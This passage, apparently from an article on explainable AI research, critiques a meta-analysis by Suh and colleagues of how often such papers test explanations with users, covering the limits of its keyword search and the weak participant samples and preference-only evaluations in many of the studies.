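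The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", so they would have missed a study whose abstract used other wording, such as "twelve radiologists assessed the heatmaps". They did not check a sample of the other 18,001 papers to see how many user studies they had missed. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested explanations with users. They respond that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would still be only 7%.

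A study can also ask people about explanations without testing them. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report their number of participants, and many did not describe the participants' expertise. Some had only two or three domain experts, and others used students in place of the doctors or pilots the method was intended for. Many evaluated the method only by asking participants whether they thought it was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative, and participants can answer both questions without finding out whether any of the explanations are true.
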